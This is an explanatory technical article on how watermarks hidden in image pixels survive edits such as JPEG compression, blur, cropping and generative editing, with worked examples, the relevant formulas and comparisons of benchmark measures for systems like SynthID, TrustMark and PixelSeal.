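# How well data hidden in images survives common photo edits

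## How an image carries hidden bits and what an edit does to them

Digital image watermarking changes a picture's pixels so slightly that a viewer should notice nothing, but software can later recover information from them. The added signal is the watermark, and the string of bits it carries is the payload. Research began in the early 1990s, mostly with copyright in mind. New methods today are mainly meant to mark pictures that generative models produce. Google alone had marked over ten billion images and video frames by late 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

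Data hidden in a picture has to survive the edits people make after its release. For example, a news agency might publish a photograph of a harbour, 512 pixels on a side and in greyscale to keep the arithmetic simple. Before publication, a program called the embedder writes a number into the pixels that identifies the photograph in the agency's files. A reader saves the picture, crops off a strip of sky, brightens the rest and posts it on a social network, which shrinks the file and compresses it again. Months later, someone who doubts the caption runs another program, the extractor, on that copy. If the extractor recovers the number intact, the agency can look up where the photograph came from. If a few bits are wrong, the number points to another record or to none, unless the payload includes spare bits for repairing errors.

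### Steganography, metadata and fingerprints

Steganography uses much the same tools as watermarking, but its purpose is to keep anyone from suspecting that a message exists. It fails if the message is discovered, even if nobody can read it. A robust watermark can be public knowledge. Google, for example, openly says that it marks its images, and this doesn't weaken the scheme. But the watermark has to survive edits by people who don't know or care that it is there.

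File metadata is stored in text fields alongside the pixels. It can hold much more than a watermark, including a signed record of the picture's origin, but it is easily lost. Re-encoding the image, taking a screenshot or changing the format removes it (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*). Websites that strip fields they don't recognise also remove it. A watermark is stored in the pixels themselves, so it is copied along with them.

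Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. Software computes a short code from the image and searches a registry for a similar one. This works only for pictures that are already registered, and Gowal and colleagues warn that false matches increase as the registry grows. Short watermarks also depend on a registry, because a few dozen bits hold little more than an identifier. If the registry disappears, the watermark becomes useless.

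### Why the lowest bit is a bad hiding place

The simplest way to hide bits in the harbour picture is to store one in the last binary digit of each pixel. A grey pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and its last binary digit is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. To store a 0 in a pixel of value 155, the embedder changes the value to 154, a difference too small to see. At one bit per pixel, the picture can hold 262,144 hidden bits.

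Saving the image as a JPEG even once ruins the hidden bits. The table shows the top row of an 8 × 8 block of pixels with them in place, and the same row after compression at a medium quality setting.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked pixel | 139 | 144 | 149 | 153 | 155 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Lowest bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same pixel after JPEG | 144 | 146 | 149 | 152 | 154 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
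| Lowest bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, two of the row's eight bits are correct. Across all 64 pixels of the block, 27 bits are correct, which is no better than guessing. Yet no pixel in the row changed by more than five levels, and the block looks much the same as before.

The hidden bits are lost when JPEG rounds the data it stores for each block. It converts the block's 64 pixels into 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of a particular wave pattern, coarse or fine, the block contains. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. In this block, 58 of the 64 coefficients round to zero. The steps at this setting run from 10 to 121. Even at quality 90, a fairly gentle setting, they run from 2 to 24. Changing a single pixel by one level shifts any coefficient by at most a quarter of a unit, far less than any of these steps.

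### Spreading one bit over many pixels

A sturdier method spreads each bit over a larger area. The embedder cuts the harbour picture into 256 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and assigns one bit to each. The embedder and the extractor use a shared secret key to generate the same random pattern of 1,024 signs, half plus and half minus. To write a 1, the embedder adds 2 to every pixel under a plus and subtracts 2 from every pixel under a minus. To write a 0, it does the reverse.

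The extractor flips the sign of every pixel value marked with a minus, then adds up the block. The average brightness cancels out, leaving 2,048 or −2,048 from the watermark plus a random remainder from the scene. If pixels typically differ from the block's average by 20 levels, that remainder is usually about 640 in either direction. The sign of the total gives the bit, so the extractor misreads only about one block in 1,500.

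Methods that mark a finished picture mostly share this form:

marked image = original + strength × signal(image, payload)

The embedding strength in the harbour example is 2. In current systems, a neural network usually produces the signal and fits it to the picture, but the signal is still added to the original image. Bistroń and Piotrowski, for example, add a brightness difference that they can scale up or down. An edit then changes the marked image, and the extractor has to read the hidden bits from the edited version.

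That procedure reads the payload without the original photograph, which is called blind extraction. Someone checking a picture found online seldom has the original to compare it with. In *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems*, an early proposal for a common benchmark, Kutter and Petitcolas judged this kind of watermarking the most challenging and also the one with the most uses.

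A generative model can also add the mark while it creates the image. The Tree-Ring method puts a pattern into the random noise the model starts from, so no unmarked original ever exists. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that some marks of this kind don't reduce image quality. The drawbacks they list are less variety in the images, a detector tied to one model, and sometimes a slow reading step that has to run the generation process backwards. Google instead marks finished images, so that one scheme covers all its models. Marking the finished image is also the only option for camera photographs.

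### Four kinds of edit

*Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) sorts edits into photometric, geometric and semantic classes. Compression and blur need a separate class because they degrade fine texture. The distinction matters because, as the harbour pattern shows, each class distorts the extractor's sum differently.

**Detail edits**, such as JPEG compression, blur, noise and downscaling, weaken the signal by removing or disturbing fine texture. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. The watermark's pluses and minuses then largely cancel, and its share of the sum drops from 2,048 to about 230. The scene's share hardly changes if the scene is smooth, so the reading becomes little better than a guess. Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that a watermark is easiest to hide in fine, faint texture, which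 is also what compression discards first.

**Photometric edits** rescale the signal by changing brightness, contrast or colour, but leave every pixel in place. Halving the brightness halves the watermark's share to 1,024 and the scene's share to 320, so their ratio and the reading stay the same. Brightening can do more harm because pixel values cannot exceed 255, and any signal above that is lost.

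**Geometric edits**, such as cropping, rotation, resizing, flipping and changes of perspective, move or remove pixels. Shifting the harbour picture sideways by one pixel leaves the watermark at full strength, but each sign now falls on the wrong pixel and the 2,048 drops to a random number of about 64. The extractor must first find the position, scale and orientation at which to read, which is called synchronisation. Removing pixels has a more predictable effect. When Bistroń and Piotrowski blanked out a fifth of each picture, about 9% of the bits came back wrong, close to the 10% expected if the blanked blocks read at random and the others were untouched.

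**Semantic edits** change what the picture shows, usually with a generative model. When such a model adds a sailing boat to the harbour, it fills that area with new pixels that never held the pattern. Many editors also redraw the whole frame, including parts that look unchanged. Bistroń and Piotrowski consider the result a different image with the same meaning, so it no longer makes much sense to ask how much the signal has weakened.

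Some edits belong to more than one of these classes. Shrinking a picture moves its pixels and also blurs them, and a small rotation usually cuts off the corners. An edit's class still predicts damage to the hidden bits far better than its effect on the picture's appearance does. Bistroń and Piotrowski compared two edits that change pixel values by almost exactly the same amount, halving the brightness and cropping to half the area. With a 64-bit payload, bit accuracy (the share of bits read correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing) was 0.9999 after the darkening and 0.507 after the crop. Across 31 edits, they found essentially no relation between how much an edit changed the pixels and how much of the payload it destroyed.

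Their networks were not trained against any edits, so the contrast is starker than it would be in a working product, but it also appears in stronger systems. Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, applied single edits to images from four recent systems. All four kept a bit accuracy of at least 0.99 after JPEG compression at quality 50 and at least 0.98 after changes of brightness and contrast. After a horizontal flip, which does not degrade the image for a viewer, TrustMark and WAM still recovered almost every bit, while Robust-Wide and VINE fell to 0.45 and 0.47. Yet Robust-Wide averaged 0.97 after semantic edits, while TrustMark fell below 0.90 on changes of content, attributes and style. A system can withstand one class of edit and fail against another, so calling it "robust" means little without naming the edit.

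Whether a watermark survives also depends on the editing model. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three watermarks that stayed detectable after JPEG compression and blur. The detectors found only 16 to 24% of the marks in a set of bedroom scenes edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that alters pictures according to written instructions. An older editor, DiffusionCLIP, left at least 95% of the marks detectable.

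### Payload, invisibility and robustness

A designer could make the harbour watermark sturdier by raising the strength, but that makes it easier to see. To measure the cost, most papers use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take the difference between original and marked image at every pixel, square it, and average the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

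in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. At strength 2 every pixel differs by 2, the MSE is 4, and the PSNR is 42 decibels.

If the agency wants 1,024 bits instead of 256, the blocks shrink to 16 × 16 pixels. The watermark's share of each sum drops to 512 but the scene's drops only to 320, so about one bit in 18 is wrong before any edit. Doubling the strength to 4 restores the old reliability but lowers the PSNR to 36. Payload, invisibility and robustness trade off against each other in this way, and with a fixed design, improving one means giving up some of another. Lowest-bit writing is an extreme case, with a huge payload, a PSNR of 51 and no robustness.

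Measurements on trained networks follow the same pattern. At JPEG quality 90, Bistroń and Piotrowski recorded a bit accuracy of 0.89 with 64 bits in a 256 × 256 picture, 0.81 with 256 bits and 0.63 with 1,024. For the 64-bit version, increasing the embedding strength by half raised accuracy to 0.92 but lowered image quality by 3.5 decibels. Doubling the original strength caused more extraction errors even on unedited pictures, partly because pixel values that exceeded the allowed range were clipped.

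How much the trade-off matters depends on how many bits the job requires. "Zero-bit" watermarks carry no message and only signal their own presence; the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) gives Tree-Ring as an example. Kutter and Petitcolas estimated that about 70 bits would cover an identifier, a year, the permissions granted and a content rating. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136 bits. Better engineering can also ease the trade-off. Bistroń and Piotrowski cite ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits with about the same image quality and robustness as its 256-bit predecessor, though its embedder is some ninety times larger.

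PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. It gives an error in a clear sky the same weight as an equal error in choppy water, where nobody would spot it. Kutter and Petitcolas objected that a pixel-by-pixel measure misjudges good embedders, which exploit this difference in visibility. Newer measures have not solved the problem. *Pixel Seal* (2025), from Meta's research laboratory, attributes visible flaws in earlier watermarks to training against MSE and LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look.

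Gowal and colleagues therefore relied on human raters. For each system, they collected 10,000 ratings on 1,000 generated images, showing raters either the marked or the unmarked version and asking them to look for flaws. VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q had excellent computed scores but did poorly with the raters, partly because small local blemishes barely change a score averaged over the whole picture. StegaStamp, an older system that often leads tests of robustness to compression and noise, had the most visible flaws.

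## How recovery is measured

An extractor returns a string of bits for any picture, even one that never carried a watermark. A test therefore has to count both wrong bits read from marked pictures and watermarks reported in unmarked ones. Papers use several measures, and the same system can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

### Single bits, whole payloads and detections

Papers usually report bit accuracy as an average over a set of marked and edited images. If 253 of the harbour picture's 256 bits are recovered correctly, its score is 0.988. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.75 is halfway between chance and perfect recovery.

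Exact recovery is the share of images from which every payload bit comes back right. Gowal and colleagues call it code accuracy. It matters more to the news agency, whose payload is a number in its files. If each of n bits is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

exact recovery = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a payload survives intact falls quickly as the payload grows. At a bit accuracy of 0.99, a 32-bit payload survives intact 72% of the time and a 256-bit payload 8% of the time.

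Detection determines only whether an image carries a watermark. The true positive rate is the share of marked images that a detector reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it reports as marked. Most detectors compute a score and report a watermark when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high, because a website that checks ten million unmarked images would wrongly flag ten thousand of them.

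Some papers instead report the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Gowal and colleagues found this measure too insensitive, because most of the curve lies at false positive rates that nobody would accept.

### Why bit accuracy misjudges exact recovery

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) presents a benchmark that reports most of these measures side by side. A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint used to find a picture's signed record of origin when the file no longer contains it. The benchmark ranks only systems whose code and trained weights both allow commercial use, and includes a few others for reference.

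Its image test uses 85 pictures: 24 small photographs from the Kodak collection, 53 larger ones from two other collections, and eight panoramas with a high brightness range. The team ran 25 configurations on these pictures. Many of the configurations were the same program at different embedding strengths. The team applied 14 edits: six kinds of compression, two reductions in size, three centre crops, a blur and two brightness changes. They did not test rotations or flips.

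To qualify for the ranking, a configuration had to keep a bit accuracy of at least 0.95 after JPEG compression at quality 75, both over all images and on the collection where it did worst. It also needed an open licence and acceptable evidence on false positives. Eighteen configurations qualified.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PixelSeal, the system from the *Pixel Seal* paper, at strength 0.15 on 85 images. After the JPEG test, 98.8% of its 256 bits were correct on average, or about three errors per image. If errors were independent, about 5% of images (0.988²⁵⁶) would have no errors. But 27 of the 85 (31.8%) had none, so the errors must cluster by image. The other 58 averaged four or five errors each.

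The surplus can't come from some payload bits failing more often than others on every picture, because that would make exact recovery lower than 5%. Part of the clustering comes from picture size. PixelSeal did worst on the Kodak photographs, which are only 768 × 512 pixels and so have fewer pixels for each bit.

Other systems do have weak bit positions. *Pixel Seal* reports that six of the 100 bits in InvisMark, a system from Microsoft, have fixed values because of how its training messages were drawn. A random payload matches all six only one time in 64, so even on unedited pictures, exact recovery of a 100-bit payload can hardly exceed 2%. In the benchmark, exact recovery averaged 0.7% over the 14 edits. *Pixel Seal* counts only the other 94 bits and gives InvisMark a bit accuracy of 1.00 on unedited pictures. Gowal and colleagues count all 100 and give it 0.95, on a different set of pictures.

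### Usable bits

A payload with a few wrong bits isn't lost if the embedder has added spare bits for repairing errors. Information theory sets a limit on how much message remains after paying for the repairs. For independent errors with probability p, each embedded bit can carry at most

usable bits per embedded bit = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a bit accuracy of 0.9, the error rate p is 0.1 and the binary entropy H(p) is 0.47, so each embedded bit can carry at most 1 − H(p) = 0.53 bits of the message. An error in one bit out of ten removes nearly half the capacity because the positions of the wrong bits are unknown. At a bit accuracy of 0.75, the capacity falls to 0.19 bits per embedded bit.

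In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue that papers should report this quantity and that bit accuracy makes no sense as a measure without error correction. In their example, a system with a bit accuracy of 0.997 still gets a 256-bit payload wrong more than half the time. That calculation overstates the failure rate because it assumes that bit errors are independent. At PixelSeal's default strength of 0.2, bit accuracy after the benchmark's JPEG test was 0.998. If errors were independent, 40% of payloads would contain an error, but the measured share was 23.5%. That rate would probably still be too high for an agency to use, so the argument for error correction holds.

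Counting total usable bits can reverse the ranking of two systems. After JPEG compression at quality 50, Gesny and Giboulot measured 0.95 usable bits per embedded bit for TrustMark, Adobe's system, and 0.88 for PixelSeal. TrustMark embeds 100 bits and PixelSeal 256, so the totals are about 95 and 225 usable bits. These are upper limits, and a designer can approach them only by using a very efficient code and knowing in advance how many errors to expect. A picture in circulation may undergo anything from light compression to a heavy crop, so real systems set aside more bits for correcting errors than the formula implies.

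### Accepting a watermark when enough bits match

Sometimes the checker already knows which payload to expect, as when the news agency only wants to confirm that a picture is the one it registered under a certain number. It can then tolerate many wrong bits, as long as an unmarked picture is very unlikely to match equally well by chance.

Suppose that an unmarked picture gives random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, all equally likely, and C(n, i) of them agree with the expected payload in exactly i places. The chance of at least k matches is therefore

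P(k, n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Kazempourradi and colleagues choose the smallest number of matching bits, k, that a random string has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching. Of the 4.29 billion possible 32-bit strings, one matches every bit, 32 miss one and 496 miss two. These 529 strings give a chance of about one in eight million. Allowing a third miss adds 4,960 strings and raises the chance to 1.3 in a million, just over the limit, so a 32-bit message needs at least 30 matching bits. With 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries, so no threshold meets the limit.

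| Payload bits | Matches needed | Share of bits | Chance match per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | impossible | – | – |
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 0.12 |
| 64 | 51 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 74 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 256 | 167 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% | 0.83 |

A longer payload can contain far more wrong bits and still pass this test. PixelSeal at strength 0.15 passed on all 85 images, although it returned a payload without errors from fewer than a third of them. WAM, which has a 32-bit payload, had a higher bit accuracy (0.994) at its default strength but failed on 2.4% of the images, because the test allows only two wrong bits in a payload of that length.

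*Pixel Seal* reports both bit accuracy and the probability that an image without the watermark would match the message at least as well by chance. By the second measure, 178 correct bits out of 256 are slightly stronger evidence of a watermark than 32 out of 32.

The limit of one in a million applies to a single expected payload. If the agency doesn't know which picture it has, it must compare the bits with every number in its registry. With N registered payloads, the risk of a false match can reach N in a million, so with a million payloads the limit guarantees nothing. Raising the threshold to 184 matches out of 256 brings the risk below one in a trillion per payload, and therefore below one in a million for the whole registry. A 32-bit payload can't reach one in a trillion even if every bit matches.

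### Error correction and TrustMark's false alarms

An error-correcting code lets the extractor repair a damaged payload without access to the original. TrustMark embeds a string of 100 bits, of which 61 carry data, 35 are parity bits and four identify the format version. The embedder computes the parity bits from the data so that any two valid strings differ in at least 11 places. A string with up to five errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so the extractor can restore it. With more than five errors, the extractor usually reports failure, though it may return the wrong string.

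At its default strength, the Q version of TrustMark returned the correct 61 bits from every image after the benchmark's JPEG test. The code's limit of five corrections mattered at a fainter setting of the P version, where bit accuracy was 0.977. If errors were independent, the code could repair about 97% of the images, but the extractor recovered only 84.7%. Clustering of errors helps a payload without parity bits, but it hurts here because the worst-affected images contain more errors than the code can fix. All of these images still passed the test of 74 matches out of 100, which allows 26 errors. When an image has six to 26 errors, the agency can confirm a number it already suspects but can't read an unknown one.

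TrustMark also uses the code to detect watermarks, and reports one whenever the repair succeeds. This rule gave many false alarms in the benchmark. The team ran each unmarked picture through the detector four times: untouched, after JPEG compression, at half size, and cropped. Depending on the version of TrustMark, the detector reported a watermark at least once for 5.9 to 15.3% of the pictures, and in 2.1 to 4.4% of all readings.

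Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that a random string has a fair chance of being close enough to a valid one to be corrected into it. Excluding the version bits, there are 2⁹⁶ possible strings and 2⁶¹ valid ones. Each valid string can be recovered from about 65 million strings with five errors or fewer. Together these make up 0.19% of all strings, so random bits should trigger the detector about once in 530 readings. The measured rates are more than ten times higher, so something else must contribute.

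One possibility is that the program also accepts weaker codes. For example, 7% of random strings would pass a code with 21 parity bits and three repairable errors. Another is that unmarked pictures don't produce random strings. False alarms did vary with content and occurred in three of the eight panoramas, but eight pictures are too few to settle the matter.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the detector's result is used. If the agency looks up the 61-bit number in a registry of a million random numbers, one produced by chance will almost never be there. But a website that labels every picture that sets off the detector will mislabel thousands. The benchmark recommends testing against an expected payload. With the threshold of 74 matches, no TrustMark version gave a false match on any of the 85 pictures.

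### Do unmarked pictures give random bits?

The thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that the bits decoded from unmarked pictures behave like independent fair coin flips. *Pixel Seal* counts the resulting formula as an advantage of watermarks that carry a payload, since it gives a false positive rate without careful calibration on unmarked pictures. Gesny and Giboulot include the assumption in their definition of a watermarking system. They also transform the outputs of each extractor they test, using a million photographs, to make the bits independent.

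Gowal and colleagues say that individual bits usually can't be modelled as fair coins, citing earlier work on Stable Signature, a method that marks images during generation. They also object to papers that calculate very low false positive rates from an assumed distribution of scores, a practice that the same work found misleading.

The benchmark's data appear to support the formula. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the bits from each unmarked picture with the payload assigned to that picture and with 50 unrelated ones. For PixelSeal, the numbers of matches closely followed the curve expected from coin flips. The highest was 158 out of 256, below the threshold of 167. None of the other systems with a reachable threshold crossed theirs either.

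However, that comparison is a weak test of the disputed point because the payloads were random. If the expected payload consists of fair coin flips, the number of matches follows the coin-flip curve for any extracted string, even if the extractor returns the same 100 bits for every unmarked picture. The formula is therefore accurate on average over random payloads, but it can understate the chance of a false match for a particular payload that happens to resemble the bits the extractor tends to return.

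Suppose each of 100 bits has a more common value that appears on 60% of unmarked pictures, independently of the others. A payload made of those values would match at least 74 bits on about one unmarked picture in 400, instead of one in a million. A company that writes the same payload into all its images, which is how *Pixel Seal* describes simple yes-or-no detection, should therefore test that payload on real unmarked pictures. An agency that gives every photograph its own random number faces less risk of such false matches.

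The number of pictures also limits how precisely the false-match rate can be measured directly. With no false matches among 85 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 4.2% at the usual 95% confidence. Edited copies don't help much because copies of one picture tend to succeed or fail together, so the benchmark counts each original only once. To show by observation alone that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need 3,688 unmarked pictures with no false matches.

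### Calibrating on real pictures

SynthID-Image, Google's system, has a detection score separate from its payload, so it can detect a watermark without an expected payload. To turn that score into a decision, Gowal and colleagues recommend conformal p-values, which require no assumption about how bits or scores are distributed. The operator sets aside n unmarked pictures, runs the detector on them and keeps the scores. For a new picture,

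p-value = (1 + number of set-aside pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the agency keeps 9,999 unmarked photographs, and four of them score at least as high as the harbour picture. The p-value is then 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. If the agency reports a watermark whenever the p-value is at most 0.1%, its false positive rate will be at most 0.1%, as long as the new pictures resemble the ones it kept.

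This method needs many unmarked pictures because the smallest possible p-value with n pictures is 1 / (n + 1). A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 pictures, and a limit of one in a million requires 999,999. The coin-flip formula reaches the same level without any pictures, which explains its appeal. However, an operator can replace the set-aside pictures when the kind of incoming image changes, without retraining the extractor.

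A second p-value, computed from watermarked images, measures whether a score is unusually low for a watermarked image. With both p-values, the detector can abstain when the evidence is unclear, and the operator can control missed watermarks as well as false alarms. The set-aside collection can include edited copies, which doubles the maximum error rate that the theory guarantees, although Gowal and colleagues never saw such an increase in practice.

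They suggest similar tests for the payload, one for each bit, combined using a standard correction for multiple tests. The correction becomes more conservative as the payload grows, so a heavily edited picture may be compatible with several payloads. The system can then abstain, and the number of compatible payloads is a rough indication of how much the picture has been edited.

### One threshold for every edit

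An operator doesn't know whether or how a picture was edited before it arrived, so has to use the same threshold for all pictures. Edits change the scores of unmarked pictures too. If blur tends to raise those scores, a threshold that gives 0.1% false positives on unedited pictures will give more on blurred ones.

Researchers can avoid this problem in a study by setting a separate threshold for each edit. Each edit then has a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% and the highest true positive rate possible at that level. No deployed detector could reproduce those results. Gowal and colleagues believe that earlier studies overlooked this and were too optimistic as a result.

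One set of tests used 10,000 photographs and 30 edits, with one threshold per system chosen so that false positives averaged 0.1% over the most severe versions of all the edits. Because this is an average, one edit may produce several times as many false positives as another.

Results also depend on how severe the edits are. Gowal and colleagues report results for random severity, drawn evenly from a range, and for worst severity, usually the harshest end of that range. Random severity estimates how often the system works on a typical edited picture, if the range is realistic. Worst severity is meant to show how well the system works on the hardest edits that still leave a recognisable picture. For TrustMark-Q, the average true positive rate fell from about 79% at random severity to 69% at worst severity.

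The most extreme setting isn't always the most harmful. Neural networks can perform worse on a slight rotation than on a quarter turn, and in the same tests WAM's detection rate for colour edits was 81% at random severity and 84% at "worst" severity. Finding the true worst case means taking the lowest result over the whole range, which requires many more measurements. Papers that test a single fixed strength, such as one angle or one JPEG quality, can miss the settings where a method performs worst.

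### Why the same label can mean different edits

A result for "JPEG quality 50" depends on the compression program and the picture size as well as the quality number. The JPEG standard doesn't define a quality scale, so each program translates the number into its own set of rounding steps. Bistroń and Piotrowski used pictures 256 pixels on a side, Gowal and colleagues mostly 512, Gesny and Giboulot 1,024, and *Pixel Seal* 1,280 for its generated images.

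PixelSeal and many competing systems compute the watermark at 256 × 256 pixels and then enlarge it to fit the picture. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, every detail of the watermark is five times as wide, but JPEG still works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The watermark is coarser relative to those blocks, and compression tends to preserve coarse patterns, so the same system can score better on larger pictures at the same quality setting.

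Differences in embedding strength can also distort a comparison. Gesny and Giboulot set every system to a PSNR of 48 decibels before comparing them. Gowal and colleagues left each system at its default, so a system with a more visible watermark could score higher for robustness.

Crop percentages are even less reliable. Kazempourradi and colleagues state how much of each side remains, so their 50% crop keeps a quarter of the picture. In *Pixel Seal*, a 50% crop keeps half the area, or about 71% of each side, which almost matches the benchmark's 70% crop. Papers also differ in where they crop and whether they enlarge the remaining piece or fill the removed area with a single colour.

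An average over many edits depends on which edits are tested. In the benchmark, TrustMark-Q's exact recovery averaged 0.85 over the 14 edits because it recovered nearly every payload after most of them but failed after the two tighter crops. Testing more crops would have lowered the average, and testing more compression settings would have raised it.

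## JPEG compression, blur and other losses of detail

Most pictures shared online are compressed with JPEG or a similar method, often more than once. A watermark that can't survive this is of little use, even if it withstands other edits. Compression, blur, noise and downscaling damage the hidden bits in related ways, and much the same math applies to all four.

### JPEG step by step

A JPEG program first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one value for brightness and two for colour. It then usually replaces every 2 × 2 square of colour values with their average, which removes three quarters of the colour data. People rarely notice, because the eye is less sensitive to differences in colour than in brightness.

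This averaging, called chroma subsampling, can erase a watermark on its own. In *Robust Spatial-Spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking*, Plata and Syga (2020) trained an embedder and an extractor without any edits. The extractor read 99.9% of the bits from untouched pictures but only 52.4% after subsampling, so the embedder had evidently used fine colour detail. Bistroń and Piotrowski avoid the problem by changing only brightness. Coarse colour patterns are safer, since averaging four neighbouring pixels hardly alters them. WAM adds a strongly coloured pattern, and its bit accuracy was still 0.994 after JPEG compression in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

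Next, the program cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform:

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ f(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ / 16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ / 16]

f(x, y) is the shifted value at position (x, y), the sum runs over all 64 positions, and C is 1/√2 when its index is 0 and 1 otherwise. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and count the half-waves across the block in each direction. F(0, 0) is proportional to the block's average. Values of F at small indices describe coarse patterns, and those at large indices describe fine texture. This step loses no information, because the reverse transform restores the block.

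The loss comes from the rounding described earlier. A program that opens the file multiplies each stored whole number by its step, so a coefficient can be off by up to half a step. In the earlier example of an 8 × 8 block whose lowest bits JPEG scrambled, the coefficient for the slow change from top to bottom is −22.6 and its step is 12. The file stores −2, which becomes −24. The coefficient for the slow change from left to right is −1.0 and its step is 11, so it becomes zero.

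### Why the cheapest hiding place goes first

JPEG rounds fine texture in larger steps because errors there are harder to see. At quality 50, the most common JPEG program uses a step of 99 for the finest pattern in the block, so any coefficient between −49.5 and 49.5 becomes zero. A watermark that adds 2 or 3 to such a coefficient is practically invisible, but compression removes it.

Making the change large enough to survive adds considerable distortion. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so a change of A in one coefficient adds A²/64 to the block's mean squared error. Pushing the finest coefficient from 0 to 50 lowers the block's PSNR to 32 decibels, while moving a coarse coefficient by one whole step of 12 leaves it at 45.

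Plata and Syga describe watermarking as hiding data in the same detail that compression tries to remove, which is the detail viewers don't normally perceive. A perfect compressor would remove all of it, including any invisible watermark. They conclude that a watermark that survives compression must slightly alter something people can see.

But JPEG is an imperfect compressor. It normally applies the same steps to every brightness block, whether the block shows clear sky or choppy water, even though choppy water can hide much larger changes. In *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions*, Dugelay and Petitcolas list using this kind of masking as one of three basic rules for robust watermarks. The other two are to spread the mark over the whole picture and to hide it in secretly chosen features of a transform, preferably the one the compressor uses.

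### Spread spectrum

*Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (Cox et al., 1997) describes a method that spreads a faint pseudo-random sequence across many coefficients that matter to the picture's appearance, so that removing the sequence would visibly damage the picture.

The harbour pattern is a version of this that works directly on pixels. To write one bit into n coefficients c₁ … cₙ, the embedder draws a secret sign sᵢ for each, sets b to +1 or −1 according to the bit, and adds a small amount a:

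yᵢ = cᵢ + b · a · sᵢ

The extractor multiplies each coefficient by its sign and adds up the results:

Σ sᵢyᵢ = b · a · n + Σ sᵢcᵢ

The first term contains the bit and grows in proportion to n. The second comes from the picture. Because the signs are random, its terms partly cancel, and its typical size is only σ√n, where σ is the typical size of a coefficient. The bit therefore stands out from the picture by a factor of

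a√n / σ

Spreading a bit over four times as many coefficients doubles this factor. With a = 5, n = 256 and σ = 20, the factor is 4, and the extractor misreads about one bit in 32,000.

JPEG adds a rounding error to every coefficient. If the errors are spread evenly over a step of size q, their mean square is q²/12. A step of 29 gives a mean square of about 70, compared with 400 for the picture itself, so the factor drops only from 4 to 3.7. The extractor misreads about one bit in 9,000, although the step is almost six times the size of the change that carries the bit.

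Averaging helps because rounding doesn't always erase a small change. When coefficients are rounded to multiples of 29, 42 becomes 29, but adding 5 takes it past the halfway point at 43.5, so it becomes 58. Few coefficients are close enough to a halfway point for this to happen, but over hundreds of coefficients, those few preserve the watermark's average effect.

This works only if the coefficients vary enough for some of them to lie near a halfway point. In a clear sky, those for fine texture may all stay within a few units of zero. A step of 29 then rounds them all to zero, with or without the watermark, so adding them up can't recover it. Such small values are common. *Content-Aware Quantization Index Modulation* (2023) notes that, apart from the block average, the coefficients of photographs approximately follow a Laplacian distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and a few large values.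 The embedder therefore has to choose coefficients that won't all round to zero under compression.

The picture's own content is the other limitation. Cox and co-authors removed it by subtracting the original picture before reading the hidden data. In the example, this would leave only the rounding error, and the factor would be 9.6. A blind extractor doesn't have the original, so it makes some errors even on unedited pictures.

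### Quantisation index modulation

*Quantization Index Modulation* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) proposed a method that keeps the picture's content from interfering with reading the hidden data. The embedder rounds each coefficient to a point on one of two interleaved grids, and the choice of grid represents the bit.

Suppose each grid has a spacing of 40. The grid for bit 0 contains 0, 40, 80 and so on, and the grid for bit 1 contains 20, 60, 100 and so on. The embedder changes a coefficient of 67 to 80 to store a 0, or to 60 to store a 1. The extractor finds the nearest point on either grid and reports that grid's bit, so it doesn't need the original value of the coefficient.

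Neighbouring points are 20 apart, so an error below 10 can't change the reading. With a JPEG step of 15, the rounding error is at most 7.5, and every bit survives. With a step of 29, the error can reach 14.5, and some bits change. The most common JPEG program uses a step of 15 for the coefficient F(3, 3) at quality 75 and 29 at quality 50.

| Stored value | Bit | After step 15 | Bit read | After step 29 | Bit read |
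|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
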